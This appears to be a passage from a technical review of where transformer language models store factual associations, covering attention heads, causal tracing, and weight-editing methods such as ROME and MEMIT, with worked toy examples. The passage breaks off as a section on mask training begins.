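Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used a method called attention knockout to find out when information moves. In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions by setting the attention scores between them to minus infinity before the softmax. Information blocked in one layer can still pass through a neighbouring one, so they blocked nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts per model from CounterFact, a dataset of facts about named people, places and things, and kept only facts that the model completes correctly.

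Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation before the critical information about the subject.

The researchers then multiplied the vector at the subject's last token by the output matrix, took the 50 highest-scoring words, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related words rose through the layers to nearly 50%. When the researchers zeroed the feed-forward outputs at this position in ten consecutive early layers, the share fell by about 88%. Zeroing attention outputs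 lowered it by less than 30%.

Their three-step account follows from these results. First, early feed-forward layers add many attributes to the vector at the subject's last token. Next, information about the relation reaches the last position of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute that fits the relation.

In the last of these steps, attention might do more than move information. In GPT-2 XL, the model's answer was the top word in at least one attention layer's output at the last position for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The answer's average rank at the subject's position was about 1,000. It should have been near the top if attention simply passed the answer along, so the heads were transforming what they received.

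A transformation doesn't have to be a lookup, though. Feed-forward layers might have written the owner of Beats Music into the stream in a form that the output matrix does not turn into "Apple". $W_V$ and $W_O$ could then convert that form into a word, using the same conversion for every company, so the head's weights would be the same whoever owned Beats Music.

Geva and colleagues multiplied each attention head's weights, $W_V W_O$, by the embedding matrix on both sides. This gives a table with a score for every pair of tokens, which estimates how strongly the head promotes one token when it receives the other. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer was among the ten highest entries for one of the subject's tokens in at least one head's table. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the most frequently involved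 heads each held hundreds of them.

This is better evidence of storage than the knockout results, because the table starts from raw embeddings, before any feed-forward layer has added attributes. But the table is only an approximation, since the heads in the running model receive vectors that earlier layers have changed. Most extractions had no such entry in the table. Giving the attention layers earlier versions of the subject's vector reduced extraction by up to half, so the heads usually depend on what feed-forward layers have added. Every prompt concerned a named subject, so categories were not tested.

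### Heads for capitals and heads for categories

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned the inspection of weights into a search over whole models, and they included a category relation. For each head they computed the table

$$M = E\,W_V W_O\,U$$

where $E$ is the embedding matrix and $U$ is the output matrix. They then took a list of word pairs for a relation and measured how often the second word was among the highest-scoring entries in the first word's row (the top 10 for most models, and the top 25 for Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary). A head counted as implementing the relation if this happened for at least 15% of the pairs. One of their 20 relations was country to capital. Another was "object to superclass", with pairs such as (tiger, animal) and (carp, fish), which is the IsA relation under another name.

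The best head in GPT-2 XL gave the right capital for 98% of countries and the right category for 43% of objects. In Pythia 12B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, the figures were 97% and 74%. To see whether chance could produce such heads, the researchers repeated the analysis with random matrices that had the same average and spread as the trained ones. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices passed the threshold for some relation, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. No random matrix passed in the other five models.

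In most of the models, the researchers passed the embeddings through the first feed-forward layer before computing the table, so part of the mapping may be in that layer. A high score is also easier to get for categories than for capitals, because a head that promoted "animal" for every input, including "table", would be right about every animal on the list.

In the more important test, the researchers removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation by zeroing their outputs at the last position. They then measured accuracy on prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "A tiger is a kind of".

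| Model | Capitals, before and after | Categories, before and after | Categories, after removing random heads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 XL | 88% → 0% | 71% → 32% | 70% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 97% → 0% | 78% → 37% | 75% |
| Pythia 12B | 97% → 0% | 78% → 39% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% → 22% | 74% → 66% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84% → 29% | 79% → 76% | 77% |

Recall of capitals collapsed in every model. Accuracy on categories fell by about half in GPT-2 XL and Pythia and hardly at all in Llama 3.1, although the researchers usually removed more heads for categories than for capitals (99 against 38 in GPT-2 XL). One possible explanation for the smaller drop is that a word's category follows partly from the general arrangement of word vectors, so many parts of the network can supply it. The search may also have missed the relevant heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, no head passed the threshold for categories,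 so the removed heads had only weak scores.

Removing the category heads in GPT-2 XL also lowered accuracy on an unrelated relation from 71% to 41%, so the effect was not specific to categories alone. In Pythia 12B, accuracy on the comparison relations fell only from 90% to 87%, and in Pythia 6.9B it stayed at 71%. The Pythia models therefore give the clearest evidence that some attention heads are particularly important for categories. However, the lists had only 46 category pairs for Pythia and 65 for GPT-2 XL, and every word was a single token.

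### Heads that add up to an answer

An attention head can help recall a fact without being able to produce the answer alone. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia 2.8B and with a small set of facts they wrote by hand. Each word's score is a sum over the parts of the network, so they could calculate how much each head added, and how much of that came from the subject or from the words expressing the relation.

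Some heads drew almost entirely on the subject and promoted words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others drew on "country of" and promoted many countries, including Italy and Spain, whatever the subject. Mixed heads did both. At the last position, the feed-forward layers also promoted countries in general, without favouring the right one. "Italy" scored highest because it was the word that both kinds of information supported.

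Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the scores of Italy and Rome, and the relation heads add 2 to the scores of Italy and Spain. Italy then has a score of 4 and the other two have 2 each, which gives Italy a probability of 79% among the three. Without the relation heads, Italy and Rome tie at 47% each. Ablating the relation heads would make them look necessary for this fact, although nothing in them connects Italy with the Colosseum.

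The subject heads look more like lookup tables. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head promoted "basketball" even though the prompt asks for a country. But Chughtai and colleagues describe these heads as reading vectors that earlier layers have already enriched and copying the relevant attributes into a form that affects the output, which would mean that the heads convert facts already in the residual stream.

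The relation heads hold something closer to categorical knowledge. After "has the capital city", they promoted many cities, which varied little from country to country. Grouping cities this way is roughly the IsA relation in reverse. The experiment did not test whether the same heads help a model complete "Paris is a".

### What attention matrices can store in principle

The lookup matrix in the example above uses a separate row for each country, which would be a wasteful way to hold many facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analyse a more compact scheme. If the vector $x_s$ represents a subject and $y_{a(s)}$ represents its answer, the matrix

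$$W = \sum_s x_s^{\top}\, y_{a(s)}$$

stores all the pairs on top of one another. Multiplying $x_s$ by $W$ gives the right answer plus some interference from the other pairs. The researchers prove that with random vectors of width $d$, a matrix of $d^2$ numbers can hold on the order of $d^2$ pairs, apart from logarithmic factors, before the interference causes mistakes.

Three facts fit into four numbers this way. Take three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Let them stand for France, Japan and Egypt on the input side and for Cairo, Paris and Tokyo on the output side. The sum is then

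$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -0.75 & 1.30 \\ -1.30 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the vector for France by $W$ gives (−0.75, 1.30), which is 1.5 times the vector for Paris. Paris gets a score of 1.5, and Tokyo and Cairo get −0.75 each. The other two countries follow the same pattern. No entry in $W$ corresponds to a single fact, and zeroing the top-left one changes the scores for all three countries, although the correct capital still has the highest score each time.

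The proof for a single matrix assumes that every input has its own output. When inputs share outputs, the capacity may be as low as $d$. Categories break this assumption, because tigers and horses are both animals. But the proof also assumes random vectors, and trained models tend to give similar words similar vectors. A matrix could then store hundreds of triplets through one strong association between the direction that animals have in common and the word "animal". Natural categories would therefore take up less of the matrix's capacity than arbitrary ones.

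Nichani and colleagues also designed a synthetic recall task, in which a one-layer transformer must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and produce the matching answer. They prove that the transformer can reach 100% accuracy in two ways. In the first, $W_V$ and $W_O$ map the subject and the relation each to the set of all its answers, and the correct answer is the one in both sets. Chughtai and colleagues found much the same arrangement in a trained model. In the second, attention only gathers the subject and relation, and the feed-forward layer holds the facts.

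They confirmed the trade-off by training small models on 1,024 invented facts. More attention weights could make up for fewer feed-forward weights, and vice versa, as long as attention had enough weights to pick out the relevant tokens. The number of facts a model could hold grew in proportion to its total number of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li had already observed nearly proportional growth in larger experiments with synthetic facts. The transformer architecture therefore doesn't require facts to be stored in one kind of layer, and where they end up depends on training.

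*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) shows how fact storage in attention weights complicates experiments. The study places feed-forward layers that already hold a set of synthetic facts inside a transformer. A correct answer doesn't show that the transformer uses these layers, because it might have memorised the facts in its attention weights, so the study introduces a measure to tell the two apart. Four changes to the architecture together brought that measure above 99%. One fixed the value and output matrices so that attention could only copy. The result doesn't show that the model would have stored facts in attention without this restriction.

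### Differences between model families

Most of the evidence for feed-forward storage came from GPT-2 and its relatives. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models from several families, using 100 CounterFact sentences. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring early feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token had a large effect, as in earlier studies. In models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, which in the 1.5B version was concentrated in one early layer. Models that DeepSeek built on Qwen behaved similarly, but its Llama-based model did not.

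A second test seemed to contradict this. Like Meng and colleagues, the researchers restored the subject's state but froze one module's output in the layers where the restoration effect was most concentrated. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, freezing attention removed 8% of the recovery, and freezing the feed-forward layers removed 84%. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 31% and 70%, so by this measure attention mattered less in Qwen than in GPT-2. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can take other routes around a blocked attention layer.

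They then zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers at the subject's last token and measured how many of the model's top 50 words were still related to the subject. Removing early attention in Qwen substantially reduced that number. They conclude that Qwen models store a substantial portion of their facts in early attention layers.

The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that early attention at the subject's position is important for recall in these models. Early attention could be combining the tokens of a name, but the pattern remained when the researchers repeated the restoration test with single-token subjects, so this cannot be the whole explanation. However, they did not examine $W_V$ and $W_O$ for mappings from subjects to attributes. An attention output that carried only the subject's identity could also restore the answer, just as a feed-forward output could in Meng and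 colleagues' traces. When Ryu and colleagues removed spans of layers from Qwen 2.5 7B, removing feed-forward layers had a larger effect on factual words than removing attention layers.

The division between families also has exceptions. Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention in the zeroing test, but the 1B and 8B Llama models did not. GPT-2 Large showed an early attention effect in the restoration test. Choe and colleagues compared feed-forward width, number of heads, key-value sharing among heads, tokeniser type and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the pattern. Every test sentence stated a fact, so there is no equivalent comparison for categories.

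Attention heads that share weights may not be separate storage places. Elhelo and Geva found that heads in Llama 3.1 that share keys and values often implement the same relation. Masking weights in a shared $W_V$ also affects every head in the group.

### The attention spike in diffusion models

In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (October 2026), Guo, Mao and Guo reported an early attention effect and identified its cause. They studied LLaDA, one of the masked diffusion models that Park and Jo had traced. They replaced the subject with blanks instead of adding noise to it. Blanks appear throughout these models' training, so this method avoids the objection that noise puts the network in an unfamiliar state.

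Restoring attention in the first layer (layer 0) alone recovered about 23% of the lost probability at the subject's position, while no single feed-forward layer recovered more than about 3%. Restoring feed-forward layers 1 to 8 together recovered 78%, and adding the attention output from layer 0 raised this to 94%. The feed-forward contribution was larger but spread over several layers, so restoring one layer at a time hid it and gave results that could be mistaken for evidence that the first attention layer stores facts.

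The researchers next restricted which tokens the subject could draw on in layer 0, and measured how much of the attention effect remained.

| What the subject's tokens could draw on | Share of the layer-0 attention effect |
|---|---:|
| Words expressing the relation | 84% |
| Tokens of the subject | 21% |
| Each token on itself only | 3% |
| Blanks | 0% |

Guo and colleagues interpret the spike as attention in layer 0 adding the wording of the relation to the subject's vector, with feed-forward layers 1 to 8 then using the combination to look up the fact. The table supports this interpretation. In layer 0, the value vectors from the relation's words contain nothing about the particular subject, so they can't carry its attribute. A lookup from subject to attribute would have to use the subject's own tokens, which account for a much smaller part of the effect.

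A separate document-retrieval test is consistent with this reading. The researchers used the vectors at the subject's position to choose among four facts about the same subject. After they subtracted what layer-0 attention had brought in from the relation's words, their accuracy in choosing the fact fell to chance, but they could still identify the right subject every time. When they substituted the contribution from a different relation, their choices shifted towards facts with that relation.

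This explanation doesn't directly apply to Choe and colleagues' results, because in GPT-2 or Qwen the vector for "France" in "France has the capital city" cannot contain anything about the words that follow it. In Dream, the other diffusion model that Guo and colleagues traced, the early attention effect extended over layers 0 to 5. Dream may have partly inherited this wider band from Qwen 2.5, but the breakdown by source token comes from LLaDA, so it doesn't show what the additional layers do. The traces again used CounterFact, and results could differ for a prompt such as "A tiger is a kind of".

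## Editing weights as a test of where a fact is stored

Researchers also test where a fact is stored by changing one weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer. If the edit works, they conclude that the matrix stored the original fact.

Changing a fact by editing weights looks like safer evidence of where the fact is stored than ablation does. Zeroing weights can break recall in many ways, but making the model place one landmark in a new city, under every phrasing and without relocating other landmarks, seems to require control over the stored association itself. Meng and colleagues made this argument for ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which they used to follow up their causal tracing results. They reasoned that an edit that carried over to new phrasings and left other subjects unchanged would show that they understood how the model stores facts.

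### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME changes only $W_{\text{out}}$ in one feed-forward layer. It treats that matrix as an associative memory that turns a key $k$ into a value $v$. The key is the full set of the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value is the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream there.

1. **Find the key.** The experimenter runs the subject's name through the model after 50 short random prefixes and averages the neuron activations. The result is $k_*$.
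2. **Find the value.** Gradient descent searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the new answer likely when it replaces the layer's normal output. The search also tries to keep the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" unchanged, which protects the subject's category.
3. **Change the matrix** so that it turns $k_*$ into $v_*$.

With vectors written as rows, the third step is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{C^{-1}k_*^{\top}\,(v_* - k_*W)}{k_*\,C^{-1}k_*^{\top}}, \qquad C = \sum_j k_j^{\top}k_j$$

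The term $v_* - k_*W$ is the difference between the desired output and the current one. $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys the layer normally receives. The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. Many changes to $W$ would produce $v_*$, and this one causes the smallest total squared change in the outputs for ordinary keys.

Consider a layer with two neurons whose three outputs are the scores of Paris, Tokyo and Rome. France activates only the first neuron, so its key is (1, 0), and Japan activates both, so its key is (1, 1). The matrix

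$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 & 0 \\ -5 & 5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives (5, 0, 0) for France and (0, 5, 0) for Japan. Suppose we want to make Rome the capital of France, so $v_*$ is (0, 0, 5) and the difference from the current output is (−5, 0, 5). If these are the only two keys, $C^{-1}k_*^{\top}$ is the column (1, −1) and the denominator is 1. The edited matrix is then

$$\hat{W} = W + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -5 & 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 5 \\ 0 & 5 & -5 \end{pmatrix}$$

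France now gives (0, 0, 5), and Japan still gives (0, 5, 0). Without $C$, the edit would have changed only the first row, and Japan's output would have become (−5, 5, 5), a tie between Tokyo and Rome. A real layer has far more keys than neurons, so an edit can keep side effects small but can't eliminate them.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact by replacing true answers with false ones. In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the false answer became more likely than the true one in 100% of cases on the original prompt and 96.4% on rephrasings. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the true answer was more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered that figure to 40.4%. An editing method based on Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons hardly worked. The false answer was more likely in 28.7% of cases,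 compared with 22.2% in the unedited model.

Meng and colleagues also varied which layer and token they edited. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and they carried over to rephrasings best around layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 17. The researchers took this match as confirmation that the layers store the facts. But they also conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit could succeed at one layer even if training had stored the fact in another.

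For comparison, Meng and colleagues edited attention weights in layer 33, where attention had a large tracing effect. The edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome on the original prompt, but still called it a symbol of France when asked what it was. They concluded that late attention turns a recalled fact into words. But the comparison wasn't equal, because they edited attention by fine-tuning with a tight limit on how far each weight could move, and they changed $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ but not $W_O$, where a lookup head could store its associations.

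### Spreading an edit over several layers

ROME works poorly for many facts at once. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, ROME's performance was already declining at 32 successive edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method that inserts thousands of facts together and divides the change among several layers.

In GPT-J they chose layers 3 to 8 on the basis of causal tracing. For each fact, MEMIT first finds the change to the residual stream at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. If the rows of $K$ are the new keys and the rows of $V$ are the values that a layer should produce for them, the change to that layer's matrix is

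$$\Delta = (C_0 + K^{\top}K)^{-1}K^{\top}(V - KW)$$

$C_0$ is $C$ multiplied by a factor that sets how much weight the old associations get. ROME makes the layer produce the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT balances errors on the new facts against errors on the old ones.

After 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J, the false answer was more probable than the true one in 98.9% of cases on the original prompts and 88.6% on rephrasings. For similar subjects, the true answer was more probable in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before editing. ROME scored about 50% on all three measures after the same number of edits.

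MEMIT's success is weaker evidence about location than ROME's would be. It shows that six layers can together supply a new answer, but the researchers chose to divide the edit equally among them. The edits also work in only one direction. An edit that makes the model say Tim Cook runs Apple doesn't make it name Tim Cook when asked for Apple's chief executive, so that requires a second edit.

### Edit success does not follow tracing results

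Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing results averaged over many facts. If tracing finds where each fact is stored and editing works best there, the two methods should also agree for individual facts. Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J with 652 facts from CounterFact that the model completes correctly.

They first traced each fact through the feed-forward layers, restoring five layers at a time, and recorded the share of lost probability that each restoration recovered. For many facts, the largest effect was in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at layer 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 or 28. They scored success as the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. If the probability goes from 0.02 to 0.98, the score is 0.96 divided by 0.98, or about 98%.

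At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits were slightly less successful on facts with strong tracing effects. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect to the regression raised this to 94.8%.

These numbers are less striking than they look, because the average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. That left very little variation for tracing to explain, so the 94.7% probably reflects mainly the failure at layer 28. ROME changes the output at the subject's last token, and after the final layer there is no attention left to carry the change to the end of the prompt. The edit therefore fails at that layer regardless of where the fact is stored.

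Success on rephrasings varied more, so it is a fairer test. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance in it and tracing added 2.4 percentage points, so tracing was a poor guide here too. Hase and colleagues also looked at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, since these seemed the most likely to have a definite location. Tracing added 0.2 points for these facts. The researchers got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and when they located facts by zeroing feed-forward outputs instead of restoring them.

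Inserting a false answer might be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so the researchers tried four others. Tracing Reversal trains the model to give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject. Fact Erasure lowers the probability of the true answer, and Fact Amplification raises it. Fact Forcing, the closest match to causal tracing, adds noise to the subject and trains the model to give the true answer anyway. The table gives how much of the variance in edit success the choice of layer explains, and how many percentage points tracing added.

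| Type of edit | ROME: layer choice | ROME: added by tracing | Fine-tuning five layers: layer choice | Fine-tuning five layers: added by tracing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| False answer (original test) | 94.7% | 0.1 | 77.5% | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | 29.4% | 1.5 | 75.1% | 0.1 |
| Fact Erasure | 85.7% | 0.0 | 69.8% | 0.2 |
| Fact Amplification | 88.0% | 0.0 | 42.4% | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | 42.2% | 0.3 | 63.4% | 3.2 |

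Only Fact Forcing with fine-tuning showed a clear positive relationship between tracing and edit success, and even there tracing added just 3.2 points. Hase and colleagues attribute the relationship to the noisy input, since Fact Amplification has the same target answer but no noise. In Fact Erasure, knowing where tracing located a fact gave almost no help in choosing where to erase it. This result matters most for masking experiments, which also try to suppress the right answer.

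The researchers also checked whether an edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject. Before editing, they had GPT-J continue prompts of the form "The Space Needle is a", and after editing they measured its perplexity on that text. Edits to later layers generally did less harm on this measure, the opposite of the trend on their other measures. Changing one fact can thus affect how the model categorizes the subject, and the best layer for changing the fact may not be the best one for preserving the subject's category.

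Hase and colleagues still consider tracing useful. They think it shows where the model's activations carry factual information as it processes a prompt, while editing shows where to intervene to change the answer. They credit tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, and ROME does work better on average at that token than at others.

A near-zero correlation between tracing results and edit success can't show whether tracing, editing or both fail to find where a fact is stored. Edits might work in layers that don't store the fact, and there is separate evidence for this. Tracing might point to the wrong layers, since a restored activation can carry the subject's identity without carrying the fact.

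### How an edit can work in a layer that never held the fact

ROME's formula works regardless of what the matrix stored before the edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba (2024)* notes that any linear transformation can be treated as an associative memory, and applies ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a language model architecture without attention layers.

The toy model shows what this means for localisation. Leave the original layer as it was, so that it still gives Paris a score of 5 for France. Add a second layer with the same keys whose matrix is all zeros, so it stores nothing about capitals. If we ask ROME to make this empty layer produce (0, 0, 10) for France, the formula gives

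$$\hat{W}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 10 \\ 0 & 0 & -10 \end{pmatrix}$$

For France, the two layers together now give (5, 0, 10), and Rome has a probability of 99.3%. For Japan, the second layer adds nothing, so Tokyo is unaffected. The edit is effective and specific, but it leaves the weights that store the real capital unchanged.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer of GPT-J overrides information that accumulates in others. They summarise the idea by saying that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. One difficulty they note is that reordering a transformer's layers usually damages it badly, which makes it surprising that where new information enters matters so little.

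*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains in more detail how an intervention can make a layer appear to store a fact. In GPT-2 small, $W_{\text{out}}$ converts 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Activity along these directions can still differ between two subjects, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. An intervention can link that difference to another direction that does affect the output but is normally inactive, and the model then behaves as though the layer had held the fact all along.

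The researchers made GPT-2 XL give another subject's answer by changing neuron activity in one layer along a single direction. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of that direction that the layer's output matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, ignores. Replacing the layer's entire activity with its activity for the other subject also had almost no effect, so the layer was not normally supplying the answer. They then showed that, in many of the middle layers, a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction.

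They also tested GPT-2 small on the earlier task of choosing between names such as John and Mary. After replacing a feed-forward layer's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction along which intervening strongly changed the model's choice. Random weights contain nothing from training, so the intervention could not have depended on information stored in them.

This does not show that every ROME edit relies on an inactive pathway. An edit could also modify a layer that does store the fact, and the edited model's behavior would look the same in both cases. A rank-one edit needs neuron activity that distinguishes the subject and an output that later layers respond to, and many layers can provide both.

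### One mask that reverses many edits

If an edit only overrides a fact, the original answer should still be recoverable. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Mask to Rule Them All* by using a mask to set some weights to zero in the matrix that ROME or MEMIT had edited. They trained a single mask on thousands of edits, so it removed the same weights whatever the fact. They trained it to make the original answer more likely than the edited one, while removing few weights and keeping the model's other predictions close to those of the unedited model.

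The ROME experiment used 3,000 separate edits to train the mask and 1,700 others to test it, all from CounterFact. The MEMIT experiment inserted 1,000 facts together, trained the mask on the last edited layer, and tested it on a new batch of 1,000. An edit counts as reversed if the original answer becomes more likely than the edited one. Before masking, at most 7.2% of edits met this criterion, and far fewer did in most settings. The fifth column gives a stricter measure, the share of unseen edits for which the masked model's most likely word matched the unedited model's.

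| Edit and model | Weights removed from the edited layer | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed | Original top word restored | Perplexity: unedited → edited → masked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% | 17.8 → 44.5 → 25.7 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% | 9.5 → 9.6 → 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% | 7.4 → 8.1 → 7.8 |
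| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% | 17.8 → 17.9 → 19.0 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% | 9.5 → 10.8 → 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% | 7.4 → 7.7 → 7.7 |

The results on unseen edits are important because a fixed pattern of zeros can't contain the original answers to 1,700 questions that played no part in its training. Those answers must have survived in the model. The ROME masks also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama for ten relations that were absent from training.

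In GPT-2 XL, the masked weights had changed on average about a tenth as much as the edited weights overall, so the mask was not just deleting the largest changes. Zeroing the weights that had changed most also worked, reversing over 90% of edits, but it required removing 30% of the matrix.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it. For ROME, this follows partly from the design, since the method changes only one matrix. But the reversals show that the remaining weights were usually enough to produce the original answer, even after the mask had also deleted about a tenth of the edited matrix. This is evidence against the idea that the old fact was stored only in the edited weights.

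However, the models gave some of the "old facts" very low probability even before editing. The unedited GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of 0.045, compared with 0.27 for the facts in Meng and colleagues' tracing experiment. In the unedited Llama the average was about 0.00002, and the edited answers reached only about 0.0002 after editing. The original answer can therefore become more likely than the edited one while both remain very unlikely. Recovering the original top word is better evidence that the mask restored the model's earlier behaviour, although that word may not have been the correct answer.

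Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer's output raised the score of an answer, to explain how edits suppress facts. In GPT-2 XL, ROME increased the edited layer's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55. Later attention layers then contributed much more, while later feed-forward layers contributed roughly the same for edited and original facts. In Llama, the attention increase came mainly in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed most or all of these increases. The researchers call the effect overattention and argue that edits work by diverting later attention towards the new signal.

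But later attention would also contribute more if the edit had overwritten the fact. In Meng and colleagues' account, attention copies what the feed-forward layers have written, so a stronger signal at the subject leads to a larger attention output at the end of the prompt, even if the model attends to the subject no more than before. The measurements show that attention carries the edited answer forward, which is compatible with either suppression or overwriting.

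Another experiment kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Holmov and colleagues infer that edits need the masked weights. The size of the drop suggests that most edits do rely on them, but more than a third succeeded without them, so those weights aren't strictly necessary. A random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop comes simply from damaging the layer.

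They also use suppression to explain why edits often fail to carry over to related facts. Edits could also fail to carry over because the model stores related facts as separate associations, so that completely overwriting one leaves the others unchanged.

### What a successful edit proves

A successful edit shows that changing the edited weights can change the model's answer. Those weights might store the fact, or they might help to read it out. In the earlier toy example, an attention head copies "France" to the end of the prompt, and a later layer converts it into Paris. Changing the head's output matrix so that it sends "Japan" in place of "France" would make the model answer Tokyo. The edit would work under every phrasing and leave questions about other countries unchanged, even though the head stores no capitals. If the same head also copied the subject for questions about currency,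 the model would answer that France uses the yen. Testing other facts about the same subject can therefore expose some edits that changed the readout, but an edit that passes could still be an override in a layer that never stored the fact.

ROME worked almost equally well in GPT-J at eight of the nine layers that Hase and colleagues tried, from layer 1 to layer 25. These edits therefore don't show that a fact is stored in only one layer. If a successful edit proves storage, then nearly every layer stores each of these facts, and if it doesn't, the success at layer 6 gives no reason to place the fact there. A fact could still be stored in a single layer, but identifying that layer would require another kind of evidence.

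Even when edits succeed in one place and fail elsewhere, the failures can come from the editing method rather than from where the fact is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, demonstrated this with truthfulness rather than single facts. They used Alpaca 7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Following an earlier study, they trained a simple classifier on each head's output to separate true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads whose classifiers were most accurate.

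Adding a vector computed from average activations to the selected heads improved the model's answers much more than doing the same to random heads. This looked like good evidence that the selected heads were special. But with a better edit, trained to produce truthful and informative answers, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the selected set, and both came close to training the output matrices of all the heads.

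Sixteen heads might give an optimiser enough freedom to produce any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch repeated the test with single heads. Of 24 chosen at random, five were about as effective as training across all the heads, and none of the five had stood out in the original search. The heads that search had selected kept a small advantage when the model scored fixed answers in a multiple-choice test, so they may have some connection with truthfulness. But editing other heads could also change the model's written answers.

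Meng and colleagues' attention edits could also have failed because of the editing method as much as the module. To compare modules fairly, an experimenter would need to search for the best edit in each one, with similar freedom to change weights and the same tests on rephrasings and other subjects. Even then, a clear difference would show only which module is easier to edit, which may not be the one that stores the fact.

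## Training a mask to remove chosen knowledge

In the editing experiments, researchers chose a layer or a set of heads and tested whether changing it worked. In mask training, researchers instead specify which knowledge the model should lose and which it should keep, and gradient descent searches millions of weights for a small set whose removal has that effect. Holmov and colleagues used a trained mask to undo ROME edits. Bayazit and colleagues used one to suppress knowledge that GPT-2 learned in its original training.

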